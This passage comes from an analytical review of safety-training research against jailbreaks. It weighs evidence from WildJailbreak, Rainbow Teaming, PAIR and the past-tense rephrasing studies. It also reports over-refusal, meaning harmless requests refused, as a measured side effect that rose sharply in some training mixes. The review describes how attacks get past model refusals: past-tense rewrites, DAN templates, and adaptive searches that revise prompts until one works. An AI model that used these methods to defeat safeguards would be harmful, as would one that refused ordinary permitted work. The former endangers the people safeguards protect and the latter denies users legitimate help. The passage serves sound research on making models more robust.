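Three categories are limited evidence, however, and the paper offers a second explanation, which is that an abrupt refusal conflicts with the model's basic training to continue a text coherently. That conflict would be strongest for unfinished prompts and may not arise for the complete prompts in WildJailbreak.

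Combining tricks raises a similar problem. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, argue that a model can learn to handle several tricks separately but not together, and that no corpus could include every combination. Their evidence is limited, since they tested only 70 prompts on one model. One pair of tricks also worked as well as all three together, and a recombined corpus can cover pairs far more easily than larger combinations.

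Local learning can also explain over-refusal. A model that relies on the refusal triggers described by Xue and colleagues will refuse harmless prompts containing them and comply with harmful prompts that don't.

### The moving target

Supporters of the moving-target view focus on what happens after a model is trained, more than on how well it generalises from a corpus. A corpus records the attacks known at a certain date, and attackers try something else when those stop working. Safety training also changes the model, so its remaining weaknesses may differ from those the old attacks exploited. Developers therefore have to search for attacks on the current model, train on what they find, and search again.

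Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, argue that most safety-trained models learn from fixed sets of known attacks and do not change after release. They cite the November 2023 version of GPT-4, which a new method called CodeAttack jailbroke in March 2024. The example shows that new attacks appear quickly, but it does not show that retraining against regenerated attacks would have stopped CodeAttack.

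Liu, Jiang and colleagues, in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, add that attackers have the same problem. In the usual sequence, they write, "attackers overfit to obsolete defenses while defenders lag behind emerging threats". An attack program trained against a frozen model learns to exploit that model's faults and isn't trained to find others. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* describes training on collected prompts as "a static defense that falls behind as new attacks appear". Both papers propose training an attacker and a defender together.

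The contrast with a fixed corpus is easiest to see in symbols. Let $h(x,\pi)$ be the expected harm when a model with behaviour $\pi$ replies to prompt $x$. Training on a corpus of $N$ attacks aims, roughly, at the first of these goals, and training against a live attacker aims at the second:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(x_i,\pi) \qquad\qquad \min_{\pi}\ \max_{x}\ h(x,\pi)$$

A model can do very well on average even if one unlisted prompt defeats it every time. Such a model fails the second goal, because the attacker may choose any prompt.

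Liu and colleagues turn this into a conditional guarantee. If the two sides reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy, the defender will reply safely to any adversarial prompt. Otherwise, the attacker could do better by switching to a prompt that drew a harmful reply. In practice, training may never reach an equilibrium, and a real attacker program can only try prompts it can write. The guarantee also covers only safety, so a model that refused everything would satisfy it.

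*Rainbow Teaming* took a simpler approach, alternating between search and fine-tuning. The researchers expected further rounds to make the model more robust, but they fine-tuned it only once before repeating the search, so they did not test this.

### Common ground

In all three views, the goal is a model whose reply depends on what the user asks for. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) calls jailbreaking "a failure of invariance", because changing the prompt's surface form changes the reply. The views differ on how much of this invariance a model can learn from a set of examples.

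No paper in this literature disputes that training on an attack helps against that attack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, whose work best supports the view that learning is local, closed the past-tense gap by adding past-tense examples. Wang and colleagues, who argue for lifelong alignment, grant that existing defences also generalise to some unseen attacks.

Supporters of coverage accept that a corpus goes out of date and that developers must update it. *WildTeaming at Scale* calls for a "dynamic pipeline" that alternates between finding weaknesses and correcting them, and Wu and colleagues plan for new jailbreak methods. But developers may not need to attack the current model to update their data, because adding newly published tactics to a general-purpose corpus might be enough.

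Some researchers have contributed to more than one view. Liwei Jiang led the WildTeaming work and is a co-author of *Chasing Moving Targets*. Haoyu Wang and Zeyu Qin are the first two authors of both the 2025 paper on superficial shortcuts and the one on lifelong alignment. The views are compatible, since someone who thinks models learn locally has good reason to want fresh examples.

### Five questions that separate the views

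The views lead to different predictions on five questions. The people who hold them did not state most of these predictions, but the predictions follow from the arguments above.

| Question | Coverage | Local learning | Moving target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do gains transfer to attacks from other sources? | Mostly, because the sources share tactics | Only to attacks close to the training prompts | To older attacks, but less and less to newer ones |
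| Does the model resist unseen tactics and adaptive attackers? | Yes for tactics that resemble trained ones, and adaptive attackers need new tactics to succeed | Poorly, and adaptive attackers succeed by rewording old tactics | To some extent for unseen tactics, but poorly for adaptive attackers unless training included them |
| Is variety of tactics the cause of the gain? | Yes, more tactics help even when the number of examples stays the same | Only because varied examples lie close to more of the test attacks | Partly, but it matters more that the attacks work on the current model |
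| How much data is enough? | Enough to include the common tactics in many combinations, after which gains level off | More examples of the same forms soon stop helping, and each distant form needs its own | No fixed amount, and a small fresh set can be worth more than a large old one |
| Do regenerated attacks beat a fixed corpus? | Only slightly, if the corpus is broad and developers add new tactics | They repair the weaknesses they find and leave others open | Yes, and the advantage grows over repeated rounds |

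If attacks from another source resemble the training prompts in both tactics and wording, a good score on them is consistent with both coverage and local learning. If a model fails on familiar tactics in unfamiliar wording, that counts against coverage. Local learning is less plausible if the model resists tactics that are far from anything in its training data, by a measure chosen in advance.

An adaptive attacker's success rate also doesn't show which view is right, since supporters of every view can expect it to exceed the rate on a fixed test. The content of the successful prompts is better evidence. If they use tactics missing from the corpus, supporters of coverage can say that the corpus was incomplete. If they use new versions of tactics that appeared thousands of times in training, the model never learned to recognize the harmful requests behind those tactics.

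To test the effect of variety, researchers need training sets with the same size and underlying requests but different numbers of tactics. TRIDENT attempts this with ablations that remove one kind of diversity at a time. Even if a model trained on the more varied set did clearly better, the reason would be uncertain, because a set with more tactics is also more likely to contain something close to each test attack. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to include test attacks that are equally distant from both sets.

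Studies of dataset size have the same problem when a larger sample also includes more tactics. Adding new tactics helps show what share of attackers' tactics a corpus must include, while adding more examples of tactics already in the data does not. If the attack success rate on outside attacks levels off while still high, more data of the same kind will not provide the protection that supporters of coverage expect.

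Comparisons between models trained on fixed attacks and models trained on regenerated ones need equal computing budgets, since repeated searches use far more computing power than reusing a published dataset. They also need an attacker that neither model has trained against. Otherwise, as in a same-generator test, the comparison favours whichever model has trained against that attacker.

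## Measured gains on attacks from inside and outside the corpus

Supporters of all three views expect a model to improve on new prompts from the generator that produced its training data, but they disagree about attacks from other sources. In both founding experiments, one with WildJailbreak and one with the Rainbow Teaming archives, the gains were very large on prompts from the experiment's own generator. On outside attacks, the WildJailbreak gains were smaller, and the Rainbow Teaming gain is based on a handful of successful attacks.

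### The WildJailbreak experiment

*WildTeaming at Scale* started with the base version of Llama 2 7B, which had learned to continue text but had not been trained as an assistant. The paper fine-tuned it on 500,000 examples for two epochs (two passes through the data). About 300,000 examples came from Tulu2Mix, a general dataset for training models to follow instructions. The other 200,000 came from WildJailbreak, 50,000 from each of its four parts.

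Before combining the two datasets, the researchers removed every Tulu2Mix example whose reply contained a stock refusal phrase, because some of these replies began by refusing a harmful request and then complied with it. Training on them would have taught the model to do the same.

Three comparison models were trained without WildJailbreak. One used only the filtered version of Tulu2Mix, one used the original version with its refusals, and one used the filtered version plus three older public safety datasets (HH-RLHF, Safe-RLHF and DAN). The table gives each model's ASR, except on JailbreakTrigger, where it gives the share of prompts the model did not refuse.

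| Test (number of prompts) | Filtered mix | Original mix | Filtered mix + older safety data | Filtered mix + WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New WildJailbreak prompts (2,000) | 71.0% | 60.4% | 67.7% | 1.7% |
| DAN templates (300) | 66.0% | 49.7% | 27.3% | 14.0% |
| JailbreakTrigger (400), not refused | 40.0% | 25.2% | 36.5% | 13.2% |
| Plain HarmBench requests (159) | 59.1% | 20.8% | 66.0% | 3.1% |

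The DAN test puts HarmBench requests inside known jailbreak templates, and JailbreakTrigger combines harmful requests with 13 categories of attack. The HarmBench classifier scored the replies in every test except JailbreakTrigger, where GPT-4 checked only whether the model had refused. A reply that neither refuses nor helps the attacker therefore counts as a failure in JailbreakTrigger, so its figures probably overstate the harm.

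Training on WildJailbreak clearly helped on all four tests, but far less on the two collections of outside jailbreaks. The model gave harmful replies to about 34 of the 2,000 new WildJailbreak prompts (1.7%) and to 42 of the 300 DAN prompts (14%). The 95% confidence intervals are 1.2% to 2.4% and 10.5% to 18.4%, so chance in the choice of prompts does not explain the gap. A larger version with 13 billion parameters had a similar gap, giving harmful replies to 1.5% of the WildJailbreak prompts and 10.7% of the DAN prompts.

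The 1.7% reflects the fine-tuned Llama 2 7B's training on 50,000 harmful prompts from the same generator as the test, rather than general robustness. The researchers also ran the WildJailbreak test on other companies' models. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 gave harmful replies to 37.4% of the prompts, and Llama 3 8B, the best of these models, to 14.8%. The gap is weak evidence that the fine-tuned model was much harder to jailbreak than either of them.

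The high starting rates on this test are also partly due to the filter, which kept only prompts that had jailbroken a weaker model. One of those weaker models came from the Tulu 2 family, which trained on much the same general data as the baselines, so the baselines faced prompts selected partly for working on a closely related model. The filter can't explain the low rate after training, since it made the test harder for the trained model too.

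### How the baseline changes the size of the gain

*WildTeaming at Scale* summarises its results as relative reductions, which depend heavily on the baseline model. The table below shows how much lower the WildJailbreak model's failure rate is than each baseline's.

| Test | Compared with filtered mix | Compared with original mix | Compared with older safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| New WildJailbreak prompts | 98% | 97% | 97% |
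| DAN templates | 79% | 72% | 49% |
| JailbreakTrigger | 67% | 48% | 64% |
| Plain HarmBench requests | 95% | 85% | 95% |

The filtered mix is the best baseline for measuring what WildJailbreak adds, because the two models differ only in that data and the longer training it requires. But nobody would release the model trained on the filtered mix. The researchers had removed the refusals it would otherwise have learned from, and its ASR on plain HarmBench requests was nearly three times that of the model trained on the original mix. The relative gains the researchers emphasise, 85.1% on HarmBench and 71.9% on DAN, use the original mix as the baseline and are the fairer guide for a developer who already has ordinary instruction data.

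Plain refusal training also did little against jailbreaks. Removing the refusals from the original mix raised the ASR by 38 percentage points on plain requests, but by only 16 points on DAN and 11 on the WildJailbreak prompts. These refusals were incidental and partly faulty, so better ones might have helped more against jailbreaks.

The baseline mix with older safety data did worse on plain harmful requests than the filtered mix, even though the filtered mix had no safety data (66.0% ASR against 59.1%). The researchers added each safety dataset separately and traced much of the problem to Safe-RLHF, which alone raised the ASR to 77.4%, while HH-RLHF lowered it to 45.3% and DAN to 53.5%.

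The replies in HH-RLHF and Safe-RLHF are the likely cause. Both datasets pair a better reply with a worse one, for use in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The better reply can still be a bad one, but the researchers fine-tuned a model to reproduce it as if it were a good example. They suggest this explanation but did not test it by writing new replies to the old prompts.

The comparison changes the prompts, the replies and the amount of data at once, so WildJailbreak's lead over the older data may come partly from its refusals. The lead is therefore weak evidence that a wider range of tactics caused the improvement.

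### What the DAN result can show

DAN is the most informative outside test because one of the baselines was trained on DAN prompts. For that baseline, DAN is close to a same-generator test, with familiar templates and new requests, yet the model still gave harmful replies to 27.3% of the prompts. The model trained on WildJailbreak, but not on DAN prompts, gave harmful replies to 14.0%.

The researchers also trained a model on the filtered mix plus the DAN data, without the other two safety datasets. Its ASR on the DAN test was 27.3%, the same as with all three datasets, so HH-RLHF and Safe-RLHF apparently added nothing there. On the WildJailbreak prompts its ASR was 68.3%, hardly better than the 71.0% of the model trained on the filtered mix alone.

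Training on WildJailbreak therefore helped a great deal against DAN prompts, while training on DAN did almost nothing against WildJailbreak prompts. Broader coverage could explain this difference, since WildJailbreak has far more tactics, but so could the 50,000 plain harmful requests with refusals that it also includes. A model that has learned to refuse a plain request is presumably more likely to refuse it inside a template. The DAN data seems to have offered much less of that practice, since ASR on plain requests remained high after training on it.

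The chatbot users whose logs WildTeaming mined probably borrowed from the same templates that DAN uses, so DAN doesn't test the WildJailbreak model on unseen tactics.

If that is right, the remaining 14% is hard to explain under the coverage view, which implies that a model should recognise common tactics in new wording. There are at least two other explanations, one being that DAN prompts may be harder because they use more tactics at once. GPT-4 found 6.57 tactics per prompt in the original collection, while the WildJailbreak test assigned one to five, with an average of three. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, since one counts tactics that GPT-4 recognised in finished prompts and the other counts tactics that the attack model was told to use. Still, the difference is large, and WildJailbreak's training prompts probably include only a small share of the possible combinations of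 three or more tactics.

Some failures may also have little to do with the templates. The DAN test draws its requests from HarmBench, and the trained model complied with 3.1% of HarmBench's standard requests without a template. The rate was 9.1% across all of HarmBench, which also includes copyright requests and requests with a supporting passage of text. If the DAN sample includes all these types, a good part of the 14% could come from requests the model would have answered even without a template. A breakdown of the 42 failures by template and request would help separate these explanations.

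Training also adds some uncertainty. Each figure comes from one run, and several models trained on smaller samples of WildJailbreak had DAN rates between 19.7% and 25.0%, with no clear trend by sample size. Another run on the full 200,000 examples might have given a rate other than 14%.

### Plain requests and ordinary usefulness

The fall from 59.1% to 3.1% on plain requests covers only HarmBench's standard subset. On the whole benchmark, the ASR fell from 54.4% to 9.1%. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 320 requests, of which the trained model complied with 29. Sixteen of those were for copyrighted text, nine concerned cybercrime, and four fell into other categories.

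| HarmBench category | Filtered mix | Filtered mix + WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, drugs | 54.8% | 0% |
| Harassment and bullying | 71.4% | 0% |
| Illegal activities | 43.4% | 1.9% |
| Misinformation | 68.5% | 3.7% |
| General harm | 66.7% | 5.6% |
| Cybercrime | 76.9% | 17.3% |
| Copyright | 33.8% | 20.0% |

Cybercrime had the highest starting ASR, so its final rate of 17.3% is still a large drop. Copyright had the lowest starting rate, which fell by less than half. In the 13-billion-parameter model trained on the same data, the copyright rate was 42.5%, perhaps because larger models memorize more of their training text. That model's rate on the standard subset was only 2.5%, so it would look like the safer of the two models to anyone who saw only that headline figure.

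The model achieved these results while still answering most harmless prompts. It refused 8.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest, compared with 8.4% for the filtered mix, a difference of one prompt in 250. On WildJailbreak's harmless adversarial prompts, its refusals rose from 0.8% to 1.6%, or from two to four in 250.

Neither test fully covers the most likely kind of over-refusal, in which the model refuses a person's harmless request because it resembles a jailbreak. XSTest prompts contain suspicious words but use no jailbreak tactics, while WildJailbreak's harmless prompts come from the same generator as the training data. A person who puts an innocent request inside a story or a DAN-style template writes it differently from how GPT-4 or Mixtral would. Testing whether the model still helps that person would require harmless jailbreak-like prompts from another source.

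General ability changed little. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores replies to 80 questions and their follow-ups from 1 to 10. The average score rose from 5.84 with the filtered mix to 6.29 when WildJailbreak was added. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often GPT-4 prefers the model's reply to that of an older OpenAI model, the rate fell from 75.9% to 74.6%.

Compared with the original mix, AlpacaEval rose from 72.7% to 74.6%, and the MT-Bench gain was slightly smaller than over the filtered mix. A workshop version of *WildTeaming at Scale* gives the MT-Bench gain over the filtered mix as 7.16%, but that figure fits the gain over the original mix, which scored 5.87.

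Both changes could be noise. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. On MT-Bench, models trained on smaller samples of WildJailbreak scored from 5.86 to 6.21, again in no clear order. Of the nine general measures in the appendix, six fell and three rose compared with the filtered mix. Grade-school maths fell from 35.0% to 33.0%, while programming rose from 36.4% to 38.7%. The data is compatible with a small loss of general ability and is not good evidence that safety training made the model more capable.

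### The Rainbow Teaming experiment

The *Rainbow Teaming* researchers started from Llama 2-chat 7B, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. Their dataset was also far smaller than the WildJailbreak mix, with 1,200 attack prompts and refusals and no general examples. At 32 examples per update, one pass takes 38 updates, compared with about 15,600 for the WildJailbreak mix. They used a learning rate, which controls the size of each update, one hundredth of the WildJailbreak experiment's.

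GPT-4 classified 92% of the 300 held-out prompts as successful attacks before fine-tuning and 0.3% (one prompt) afterwards. Llama Guard classified 95% as successful before and 0.7% (two prompts) afterwards.

This light training fixed almost every vulnerability the search had found, and the starting model probably explains much of that success. Llama 2-chat already refused most plainly worded harmful requests, so fine-tuning only had to extend those refusals to ten more styles. The base model in the WildJailbreak experiment first had to learn to refuse.

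The test is also about as close to the training data as a held-out test can be, because the same search method produced both sets of prompts and filled the same 100 cells each time. Each run builds its archive from scratch, so the test prompts aren't necessarily copies of the training prompts, but separate runs can still produce similar ones.

Selection inflates the starting success rate here even more than in WildJailbreak. The search kept prompts because they drew harmful replies from this version of Llama 2-chat, and some of them would probably have failed after almost any change to the model. The transfer results give a rough idea of the size of this effect. The four other models differ much more from the target than a lightly fine-tuned copy does, yet the average success rate on them never fell below 48%. The training must therefore have caused most of the drop in the success rate.

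The judges in this experiment were cruder than the HarmBench classifier. GPT-4 checked whether a reply contained anything unsafe, even if it didn't fulfill the attacker's request. Llama Guard checked whether the reply violated the prompt's risk category. On a sample of 100 replies, GPT-4 counted 66 successes, Llama Guard 77 and human annotators about 70. GPT-4's labels matched the humans' on 81% of the replies, and the humans' labels matched one another's on 83%.

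An 81% agreement rate can support a result of 0.3% unless most of the judge's errors are of one kind. If GPT-4, the judge, had often flagged harmless replies, the measured rate after training would be much higher. Missed successes are a greater risk, but even if GPT-4 recognised only 80% of them, the true rate would be about 0.4%. The result could still be misleading if GPT-4 systematically missed the particular harmful replies the fine-tuned model still gave.

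Other measures changed only slightly. Accuracy on grade-school maths went from 22.4% to 21.9%, and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 41.2% to 40.5%. Reward models, which are trained on people's preferences, scored replies for safety and helpfulness. The safety score rose from 0.883 to 0.897, and the helpfulness score fell from 0.518 to 0.513. The researchers attribute the small loss of helpfulness to training only on attack prompts.

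None of these measures would show whether the model had begun to refuse harmless requests that use slang, role play or a historical setting. A maths question has none of these features. Such refusals are the side effect one would most expect from training without benign prompts, and the obvious check would have been a test set like WildJailbreak's harmless adversarial prompts.

### What the 14% for PAIR counts

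*Rainbow Teaming* tests outside attacks with PAIR, a method in which a language model writes a jailbreak, reads the target's reply and revises the prompt. The researchers applied it to the 100 harmful behaviours in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. They report that fine-tuning lowered PAIR's ASR from 14% to 0%, as judged by Llama Guard, and conclude that the fine-tuning also protects against attacks outside the training distribution.

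The 14% does not come with a denominator. In an earlier comparison, the researchers ran PAIR with 20 parallel attempts per behaviour, which produced 2,000 prompts. They gave the target four chances to answer each one and counted a success if Llama Guard flagged any of the four replies. This yielded 14 successful prompts, spread over 11 behaviours. Three different rates can describe that outcome:

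$$\frac{14}{2000}=0.7\% \qquad\qquad \frac{11}{100}=11\% \qquad\qquad \frac{14}{100}=14\%$$

PAIR succeeded with 0.7% of its prompts and found at least one working prompt for 11% of behaviours. Dividing the number of successful prompts by the number of behaviours gives 14%, which is not a success rate in the usual sense because one behaviour can contribute several successes. This calculation is the most likely source of the figure, since the numbers match and the judge is the same, unless the researchers ran PAIR separately for the fine-tuning experiment and happened to get the same number.

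The choice of judge matters even more. By JailbreakBench's own classifier, only one of the 2,000 PAIR prompts succeeded before any fine-tuning, so the training had almost nothing to improve. If PAIR's true rate were one behaviour in 100, a second trial of 100 behaviours would produce no successes 37% of the time, even on an unchanged model. With Llama Guard's count of 11 behaviours, chance could not plausibly explain a fall to zero, but the result then depends on replies that the benchmark's own classifier mostly did not label as jailbreaks.

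PAIR is also a less independent test than it appears. Llama Guard scored only one of the two versions of PAIR in the comparison, and that version generated its attacks with the same language model that Rainbow Teaming used as its mutator. Although the search procedure and the harmful requests were different, phrases common in this model's output could have become refusal triggers during fine-tuning and then appeared in the PAIR prompts.

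The test was adaptive if the researchers got the 0% by running PAIR afresh against the fine-tuned model, because PAIR could then revise its prompts in response to the new refusals. It was not adaptive if they reused the old prompts. A 0% from a fresh run would be more impressive, although PAIR was already a weak attack against Llama 2-chat.

### How much can one success in 300 establish?

Low success rates from small tests leave more room for failure than they suggest. Suppose that each attack succeeds independently with probability $p$. The chance of seeing no successes in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The highest value of $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with such a result is the one that gives it a 5% chance:

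$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For zero successes in 100, this upper limit is about 3%. With one success in 300, the equation needs a second term for the cases in which exactly one attack works:

$$(1-p)^{300} + 300\,p\,(1-p)^{299} = 0.05$$

The solution is about 1.6%. The last column below shows what an attacker could do with 100 more prompts of the same kind if the true rate were at the upper limit.

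| Observed result | Upper limit on the true rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 300 (Rainbow Teaming, GPT-4) | 1.6% | 79% |
| 2 in 300 (Rainbow Teaming, Llama Guard) | 2.1% | 88% |
| 0 in 100 (PAIR, counting behaviours) | 3.0% | 95% |
| 0 in 2,000 (PAIR, counting prompts) | 0.15% | 14% |

Even if the true success rate were one in 300, an attacker with 100 independent prompts would have a 28% chance of at least one success. The Rainbow Teaming result shows that the rate on such prompts fell from above 90% to no more than a few percent, but it can't show that these attacks have stopped working.

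Assuming that the prompts are independent makes the limits too tight. The 300 prompts come from only three runs of the search, and many prompts within a run descend from the same ancestors. If they carry only as much information as 100 unrelated prompts, one success per 100 gives an upper limit of 4.7%. Counting all 2,000 PAIR prompts as separate trials is even less defensible, since each behaviour accounts for 20 of them. The 3% limit for 100 behaviours is therefore safer, though it applies to an attacker who makes 20 attempts at each behaviour.

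These limits also apply only to more attacks of the same kind, so no number of held-out archives could show how the model handles a style outside the grid. Rerunning the search on the fine-tuned model gave a 39% ASR, far above any limit in the table.

### The results by kind of test

| Training data | Test | Kind of test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | New WildJailbreak prompts | Same-generator | 71.0% | 1.7% |
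| WildJailbreak | DAN templates | Other-source, tactics probably overlap | 66.0% | 14.0% |
| WildJailbreak | JailbreakTrigger (not refused) | Other-source, tactics probably overlap | 40.0% | 13.2% |
| WildJailbreak | Plain HarmBench requests | Other-source requests without tactics | 59.1% | 3.1% |
| Rainbow Teaming | Three held-out archives | Same-generator | 92% | 0.3% |
| Rainbow Teaming | PAIR on JailbreakBench | Other-source, adaptive if rerun | 11 of 100 behaviours | 0 |

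In the WildJailbreak rows, the starting model is the one trained on the filtered mix. The held-out archives row uses GPT-4's judgements. For PAIR, the table gives a count of behaviours instead of the reported 14%.

No row clearly tests unseen tactics, because both groups of researchers held out prompts instead of tactics. Rainbow Teaming could have provided such a test by training on eight styles and testing on the other two.

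The other-source rows are evidence against the most pessimistic form of local learning, in which a model learns little beyond the generator's stock phrases. Such a model would have gained almost nothing on human-written templates, but the DAN rate fell by 52 points. Some of that drop may come from the plain harmful requests in WildJailbreak, but the model clearly learned to refuse requests worded in ways it had not trained on.

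A more moderate local-learning view fits the results about as well as coverage does. On that view, the model does well on DAN templates because they are fairly similar to WildJailbreak's prompts, as both draw on the same culture of chatbot users. It would do worse on less similar attacks, which roughly matches the order of the first two rows. One way to decide between the views would be to check whether the DAN prompts least similar to the training data account for most of the failures.

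The table also provides little evidence for or against the moving-target view. DAN and PAIR were both public before either training set, and supporters of that view expect gains on old attacks. The models are old as well. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer models start with much stronger safety training, which leaves less room for improvement on such familiar attacks.

### Later training mixes

*Tulu 3* (2024), Ai2's next general recipe, provides some evidence about how safety data in a larger mix affects other skills. Removing all the safety datasets from its supervised fine-tuning stage changed the average safety score but left most other skills roughly the same. The paper describes safety data as largely "orthogonal" to the rest, which agrees with the small changes in general ability in the WildJailbreak experiment. It also reports that contrastive prompts, which resemble requests a model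 should decline but are safe to answer, helped prevent over-refusal, as the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak are meant to do.

The comparison removes every safety dataset at once, so it cannot show how much jailbreak data contributes by itself. A developer deciding whether to include recombined jailbreaks would need a version of the experiment that removes only those and keeps the plain requests and refusals. They would also need separate safety averages for same-generator and outside attacks, since a combined average could rise mainly because of the easier attacks.

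Changes to the rest of the mix can affect robustness too. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a method that traces unsafe behaviour back to training examples and removes those responsible. The researchers tested it with GCG, which optimises strings of often meaningless text against a model, and ActorBreaker, which leads a model towards harm over a conversation. For Qwen 3 1.7B, a small open model, training on the filtered data lowered the GCG score from 47.7 to 37.0 and the ActorBreaker score from 43.0 to 36.3 (lower is safer). Removing examples at random did not help against GCG, where the score was 52.0.

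This improvement came from removing data, with no jailbreaks added. It is much smaller than the gains in the WildJailbreak experiment, but the two can't be compared directly because the attacks here are harder and the scores come from a different model. The result reinforces the warning about baselines. Two general mixes with no obvious difference in safety content can produce models about ten points apart on the same attack, and a study that adds jailbreak data to the weaker mix will report a larger gain.

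## Unseen tactics and attackers who adapt to the trained model

Most of the tests so far used attacks that existed before the trained model did. Someone attacking a real chatbot can try prompts on it and keep whatever works. In *Rainbow Teaming*, the fine-tuned Llama 2-chat gave harmful replies to fewer than 1% of the held-out prompts. But when the researchers ran their search for attack prompts again on the fine-tuned model, 39% of the prompts they found drew harmful replies, down from 92% before fine-tuning.

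### How both figures can be true

The 300 held-out prompts came from searches against the original model, and most were kept because they worked on it. After fine-tuning changed the model's replies, nearly all of those prompts stopped working, and nobody revised them.

The new search ran for 2,000 iterations on the fine-tuned model, which presumably refused many of the early prompts. But the judge only compares two replies, so the search could keep a prompt that drew a slightly weaker refusal, rewrite it, and keep the rewrite if it did better. By the end, each of the 100 cells held the best prompt found for it, and about 39 of those prompts worked. The 39% therefore estimates how often the search can find a working prompt for a cell, while the figure below 1% estimates how often a prompt written for the old model still works.

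A similar gap existed before fine-tuning, when prompts found against less guarded models almost never worked on Llama 2-chat. Fine-tuning also changes the target model somewhat, so a low success rate for old attacks is weak evidence of how often new ones will succeed.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much the fine-tuning helped. Suppose each candidate prompt for a cell works with probability $q$, and the search tries $N$ candidates per cell. It then finds at least one working prompt with probability $1-(1-q)^N$. If $N$ was the same before and after fine-tuning, and $q$ is small,

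$$\frac{q_{\text{before}}}{q_{\text{after}}} \approx \frac{\ln(1-0.92)}{\ln(1-0.39)} \approx 5.1$$

On these assumptions, each attempt became about five times less likely to succeed, so an attacker would need about five times as many attempts to do as well as before. The fall from 92% to 0.3% on the fixed test suggests an improvement of about 300 times. The factor of five is rough, because the search learns from its successes and some cells are harder than others. Fine-tuning may have blocked attacks completely in some cells and left others almost unchanged, in which case extra attempts would help only in the others.

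Supporters of coverage can point out that training on only 1,200 prompts, each assigned one style, removed more than half of the search's successes. The remaining successes are harder for them to explain. The search cannot add styles to its grid, so every successful prompt belongs to a style that appeared in 120 training examples. Local learning predicts this pattern of old tactics succeeding in new wording. The archive doesn't settle the matter, though, because its style labels don't record other tricks the mutator may have added. On the moving-target view, one would expect both the drop and the remaining 39% from a single round of training.

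### Missing tactics and fitted attacks

A jailbreak can defeat a trained model because its tactic was missing from the training data, or because someone adjusted a familiar tactic until it worked on that model. A developer can address the first problem by adding examples of the missing tactic. Adding examples may not be enough to address the second, since the model has already trained on the tactic and the attacker can adjust it again. Some tests isolate one of these causes, while others mix them.

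| Test | Is the tactic missing from the safety data? | Is the attack fitted to the tested model? |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming search, rerun after training | No, the ten styles are the same | Yes |
| One past-tense rephrasing of each request | Probably | No |
| Kinds of unfinished prompt left out of training | Yes | No |
| Optimised strings copied from another model | Probably | No |
| Optimised strings found on the model itself | Probably | Yes |

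The unfinished prompts come from *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, where training on three kinds made the model more vulnerable to most of the others, except those the paper calls structural. On most of the remaining kinds, the model also took longer to refuse. No attacker had tuned these prompts to the trained model, so the failures are due to what it did or didn't learn from the three kinds.

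### The past-tense gap

The best-known test of a tactic missing from safety training dates from July 2024. Andriushchenko and Flammarion took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each one up to 20 times as a question about the past. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a few examples to follow but did not use the target model's replies to improve the rewrites. They counted an attack as successful if at least one rewrite worked.

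| Model | Direct request | Past tense, GPT-4 as judge | Past tense, Llama 3 70B as judge | Future tense, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 51% | 59% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6% | 82% | 41% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 66% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
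| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% | 94% |

GPT-4 also judged the direct requests. The choice of judge considerably changes the size of the effect but not its direction. Twenty tries give an attacker some of the advantage of a search, so the success rate of a single rewrite is better evidence that the tactic itself was new. That rate was 57% on GPT-4o.

GPT-4o resisted an older attack better than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but it did worse on past-tense requests. The older attack used optimised strings that other researchers had found on Vicuna, and it worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to GPT-4o, according to the Llama judge. R2D2 is a more direct example, since its developers had trained it specifically against optimised strings, and past-tense rewrites still worked on 98% of requests. However, R2D2 was weak to begin with and complied with 23% of direct requests.

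The pattern of failures suggests that the models relied partly on individual words. The attack worked on nearly every request about hacking, fraud or economic harm, but less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in the last three categories contain more telling words, which remain when the tense changes. They also suggest that the future tense may have worked less well because safety datasets contain more hypothetical or future-oriented requests, or because models treat questions about history as more innocent. Under the second explanation, the gap looks less like a simple failure to recognise new wording, because people who ask about the past often do want history.

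They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to try to close the gap. The training data contained ordinary conversations and 394 past-tense rewrites of 50 requests, with each rewrite followed by the same short refusal. They tested the model on the other 50 requests and measured over-refusal on 100 borderline harmless requests.

| Past-tense refusals in the training mix | Success rate of past-tense attacks (20 tries) | Refusals of harmless requests |
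|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Every mix contained the same 394 refusals, while the number of ordinary conversations fell from about 19,300 in the 2% mix to about 900 in the 30% mix. Over-refusal rose because the model had fewer ordinary conversations to balance those refusals. The mixes didn't deliberately include harmless past-tense questions, the equivalent of WildJailbreak's adversarial benign prompts. Such questions might have taught the model to tell a history question from a disguised request with less over-refusal.

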